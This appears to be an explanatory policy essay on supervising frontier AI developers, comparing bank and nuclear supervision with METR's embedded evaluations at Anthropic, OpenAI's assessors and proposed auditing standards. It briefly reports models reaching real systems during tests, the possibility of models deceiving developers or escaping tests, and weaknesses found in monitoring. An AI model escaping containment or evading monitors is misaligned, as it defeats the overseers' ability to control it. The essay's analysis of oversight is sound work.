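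Wills's main argument for supervision is that it lets a government build expertise first and tighten its demands only if it finds a reason to. Detailed rules for a fast-moving technology soon go out of date, and many of the worst risks were still speculative when he wrote. The break-ins of 2026 have made some of those risks less speculative, which strengthens the case for giving supervisors real powers from the start.

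He acknowledges that discretion has drawbacks. A company may not know what it must do to comply, and officials may be arbitrary or so cautious that they block useful products. The order that took Anthropic's models offline in June showed how disruptive a sudden decision can be. Supervisors in regular contact with a company might have settled such a dispute earlier and with less damage, but they could also hold a grudge.

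### How it works in banks and nuclear plants

In 2014 the US Federal Reserve had a team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest and most important American bank holding companies. Each team worked on a single bank, so its members got to know that bank's systems, habits and key people. Both sides knew they would deal with each other for years, which gave them a reason to cooperate.

Bank supervisors spend most of their time reading reports, which large banks send daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly. They also occasionally examine one subject closely, and they regularly meet with everyone from directors to specialists. Thomas Eisenbach and colleagues described this work in 2015 and gave an example of a question supervisors ask in these meetings: "How did you get comfortable with that decision?" An outsider who had asked this at OpenAI in late June 2026 might have learned why on-call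 staff ignored a security alert and let a hacking test continue, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face.

The Federal Reserve mainly checks whether a bank has a sound process for finding and managing its risks, and it leaves the bank responsible for the risks themselves. Examiners check the underlying data when a subject is especially important or they suspect the bank has misled them. An AI supervisor could similarly review how a developer reaches its safety decisions and repeat a test only when the result was surprising. That would take far fewer specialists than testing everything.

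The Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives its resident inspectors offices at power plants. Being on site helps when the danger comes from physical equipment. It matters less in banking, where one American regulator keeps staff permanently at large banks but British regulators mostly do not. Most of an AI company's records are digital, so supervisors could read many of them remotely and visit only to read the most sensitive ones.

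Governments can afford supervision this close for only a small number of companies. The United States has 54 nuclear power plants, but only three to six American companies work at the frontier of AI. If the government assigned a team the size of the Federal Reserve's to each of six developers, it would need 90 to 120 people. That is more than the 71 in the two main units of the EU AI Office, but not unreasonable for a national regulator. Financial regulators usually pay for such teams by charging fees to the companies they supervise.

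### Where the comparison fails

AI supervisors would lack the kind of agreed risk measures that bank and nuclear supervisors have. Banks use "value at risk". If a bank puts its one-day value at risk at $50 million with 99% confidence, it expects to lose more than that on about one trading day in 100, or two or three days a year. If it loses more than that on ten days in a year, its supervisor has good reason to think the bank underestimates its risks, even without understanding every trade. Nuclear regulators use core damage frequency, the estimated chance per year of an accident that damages a reactor's core.

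Nobody has a comparable figure for the chance that a model will deceive its developer or escape from a test. Anthropic, for example, used a staff survey as evidence about automated AI research, but in May METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion. The survey had too few respondents, its questions were too coarse, and their framing could affect the answers. METR's earlier research had also found that people answer such questions unreliably. METR also thought Anthropic's argument had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before it could do the whole job.

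Supporters of supervision can argue that supervisors need discretion because nobody can write a precise rule about something nobody can measure. But the lack of measures also makes discretion harder to control. A bank supervisor who demands changes can point to ten bad days, while an AI supervisor who blocks a model may have only a judgement. A court would struggle to tell whether that judgement was careful or political.

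Even good measures did not help bank supervisors enough before the 2008 financial crisis. Critics said afterwards that supervisors had studied each bank closely but neglected the dangers that banks posed to one another. Supervisors have since done more "horizontal" examinations of the same subject at several banks at once. Such examinations would suit AI well. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all discovered in 2026 that their models had reached real systems during tests. An official who asked every developer about containment after the first case might have found the others sooner.

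### The private arrangements of autumn 2026

In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, and cited bank supervisors as a precedent. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the first such arrangement, which gave a METR team nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as the company's own risk assessment staff. Anthropic also gave the team's six members company equipment and a place to work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

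Anthropic says it wants to be accountable to the public but cannot publish information that would help attackers or competitors. An evaluator can read all of this information and publish conclusions, with as much of the evidence as possible. Anthropic also says evaluators should own no shares in the company they evaluate.

METR had been getting more access for about a year. When it reviewed an Anthropic report in 2025, it received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four developers let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning in early 2026. Each developer decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose.

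OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Since GPT-4, OpenAI had let outside groups test early versions of its models before release, but embedded assessors have continuing access inside the company.

| | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI | Bank supervisors |
|---|---|---|---|
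| What they can see | Nearly what Anthropic's own risk team sees | What falls within each assessor's agreed scope | Almost any document, meeting or employee |
| Who decides whether to publish | METR; Anthropic has no veto | The assessor; OpenAI can ask for a delay | The regulator, which keeps most findings confidential |
| What the company can remove | Sensitive non-public information | Confidential information | Nothing from the regulator's own copy |
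| What keeps the access going | The company's consent | The company's consent | The law |

METR has the strongest position of the private assessors. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, emphasises that METR can publish its findings even if Anthropic dislikes them. Anthropic's other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish. Anthropic is also in early talks with Hugging Face.

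Bank supervisors see more than any of these assessors but tell the public less. Banks share sensitive information with them partly because the supervisors promise to keep it confidential. The arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI inform the public better but provide less control over the companies.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The most informative case so far is METR's review of the risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026. Anthropic argued in the report that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models pursuing unintended goals was low. METR's reviewers thought this was probably true of the models Anthropic had in July (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*).

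They thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. A company could rely on excellent monitoring again for its next model, but limited ability becomes a weaker reason to think the risk is low each time the models improve.

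The reviewers had access to confidential material, including some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report. After reading these examples, they believed that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues did not need to work inside Anthropic to learn this. They began before the October announcement and relied entirely on the internal version of the report. They describe their review as fairly lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but it did neither and asked only for small changes. An official with a legal right to the same document could have learned the same thing without working at the company.

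METR published two further reports on 5 November, after seeing much more than before. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from July's models had been low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for automated research. Both could be true, because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger does. An outside opinion on such a threshold is especially useful because a company has an interest in deciding that it has not reached it.

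The companion report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR could tell readers that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some items were hard to describe without revealing them.

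Anthropic removed much more after METR had seen the company's research from the inside than when METR had read a single document, when it removed nothing. The right to publish without a veto is less useful if the most useful evidence is also the most secret. Readers who are told about the gaps at least know when they are taking METR's word for something. A regulator entitled to the unredacted report could check METR's reasoning.

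Even with more access, inspectors could not settle every question. According to METR, much of the evidence that Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Publishing it might have let other specialists help.

METR has also found previously unknown weaknesses in the systems that OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents.

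### Turning inspections into audits

The company and the assessor negotiated the terms of each of these inspections, so the inspections are hard to compare. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a common standard in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They define an audit as a rigorous outside check of a developer's practices and its claims about safety and security, based on deep access to non-public information. The audit would cover the whole company, including internal models, protection against theft and how managers make safety decisions.

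They sort audits into four "AI Assurance Levels", which tell a reader how much confidence a clean result deserves:

| Level | How much the auditor takes on trust | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company and mainly examines a particular system | The best current practice in January 2026; proposed minimum for all frontier developers |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at the company as a whole | Proposed near-term goal for the leading developers |
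| AAL-3 | Takes still fewer assumptions for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

On this scale, the outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in would probably not rank above the first level, because its scope and access were limited. Goyal and colleagues add that OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. METR's access at Anthropic looks closer to the second level, because it covers the company's work as well as its models.

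The highest level is difficult because a dishonest company could keep a model off its list or edit its logs before the auditor saw them. To rule this out, an auditor would need evidence that the company could not alter. Brundage and colleagues want governments, charities and companies to pay for research into ways of getting such evidence. Until someone develops them, even a very good auditor has to assume that the company is not lying on a large scale.

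They also want audit results to expire. An auditor would state the assumptions behind each conclusion, and the conclusion would lapse automatically if any assumption stopped being true. METR's October verdict, for example, depended on July's models having limited abilities, so the release of a much more capable model should prompt a new review, and the company should not keep citing the old one.

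Brundage and colleagues would protect auditors' independence by requiring them to disclose their financial ties and by setting waiting periods for people moving between developers and auditors. They would also make companies use standard terms, so that a company could not look for the most lenient auditor. The White House Accord, by contrast, lets each company choose its own auditor.

Some of the people who helped write *Frontier AI Auditing* worked at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, three of the organisations that OpenAI later chose as assessors. They know better than almost anyone what an audit needs, but their employers would also gain from a rule that made audits routine.

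### Too few people, and only by invitation

The newsletter writer SE Gyges, the harshest critic of the arrangement at Anthropic, answers "No" to the title question of *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026). Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced the terms, but most of the objections still apply.

Outside inspectors may not be fully independent of the companies they inspect. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. It does not take cash from developers, but it accepts free use of their models, which would otherwise cost a lot. Gyges traces $10 million of METR's funding, through the research organisation RAND, to a grant-maker whose main backers have invested in Anthropic. An accountant with such connections to a client would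 probably have to hand the audit to someone else.

METR's published work is the best reply to this. In May it rejected the reasoning in one of Anthropic's reports, and five months later Anthropic gave it more access. This suggests that METR is not afraid to criticize Anthropic and that Anthropic does not punish it for doing so. But accepting that a report was badly argued did Anthropic little harm. A harder test would come if METR found a danger serious enough to delay an important release, and it has not yet published such a finding.

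METR is also very small for the job. It had about 35 employees in September, so the six at Anthropic are about a sixth of its staff. If it sent six people to each of the five developers that have agreements with CAISI, it would have about five left for all its other work. At the Federal Reserve's 2014 staffing levels, METR's entire staff could supervise two companies.

Money is a less immediate problem for METR, which said in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, seven times CAISI's annual budget. It can hire, but it will compete with developers and governments for the same few specialists. New staff also need time to learn how a particular company works, and learning this is much of the reason for embedding them.

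Growth would also give spies more targets. Earlier in 2026, attackers stole a key from METR that gave access to public models, and they later probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Working on a company's own equipment should reduce this risk, because evaluators have less reason to keep confidential files elsewhere.

Embedded work is also hard for outsiders to check, because they cannot repeat an analysis of records they will never see. This is one reason to keep independent testing of public models even if a few organisations have much deeper access. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to a TechCrunch report that EconoTimes relayed.

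Gyges's last objection is that no law requires any of this. Anthropic can end METR's access, and METR cannot make the company answer a question or fix a problem. METR has some protection because ending its access would attract attention. But a company could instead keep the arrangement and become less helpful, and the public might not notice for months.

### Giving outside evaluators public authority

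Private evaluators could combine their expertise with some of the government's power. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, wants the US government to secure their access so they can investigate incidents and keep a permanent presence at each major developer. Evaluators stationed there could read internal messages, check logs and ask to speak to executives.

He prefers private evaluators to officials partly because the government lacks the specialists. Several agencies are also competing to run AI policy, so expertise built inside one of them might be wasted if another won. Companies' safety staff already trust evaluators, but he expects they would stop talking in an internal chat channel if someone from the NSA joined it. He also thinks placing officials inside private companies would be too intrusive, and wants someone between the companies and the government.

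Leicht does not expect Congress to act in time, so his plan could begin without a law. The White House would tell companies it wanted them to admit evaluators, and he thinks they would be too cautious to refuse. If something went wrong, a senior official could call the company and ask it to let the evaluators investigate. Contracts or an industry standards body could formalise this later, and eventually Congress could pass a law. According to Leicht, a few states, most recently California, have already adopted schemes in which private organisations verify AI developers' work.

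The informality makes the plan quick but also easy to abuse. Leicht calls government by telephone objectionable but defends it as the best option available. An official could use an inspection to put pressure on a company that had annoyed the president, and nobody outside would know the reason for the call. Giving evaluators direct contact with the White House may also stop staff from talking freely to them, since staff do so partly because evaluators are not the government.

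Brundage and colleagues would instead put a public body above the auditors. It would be a nonprofit modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the firms that audit companies on American stock markets. The government would have the final say on its standards, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. This addresses the worry about friendly auditors, but it gives no one new power over developers. Developers would feel pressure from insurers and from government departments that refused to buy unaudited systems.

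The proposals differ most in what would happen after a bad finding. Suppose an inspector discovers that a developer has turned off its monitors during a dangerous test:

| Arrangement | What can happen next |
|---|---|
| Today's embedded assessors | The assessor tells the company and may publish the finding, with redactions; the company decides what to do |
| Accredited auditors (Brundage and colleagues) | The company's board gets the full report, and sometimes a regulator does too; insurers and government buyers may respond |
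| Evaluators backed by the White House (Leicht) | The evaluator alerts an official, who presses the company to stop |
| Public supervisors (Wills) | The supervisor can order the company to turn the monitors on, or delay its next release |

Only Wills's supervisors could legally require the company to act, but they would need specialists, whom governments have struggled to recruit. They could partly make up for the shortage by hiring private evaluators for particular examinations while officials kept making the decisions. Leicht accepts that his own plan would need something similar, because evaluators can also be captured and someone in government has to oversee them.

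The European Union already has part of such a system. The Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate a model, and METR assists the EU AI Office. But the AI Act does not give anyone a permanent place inside a company, where they might notice a problem before there was a reason to investigate.
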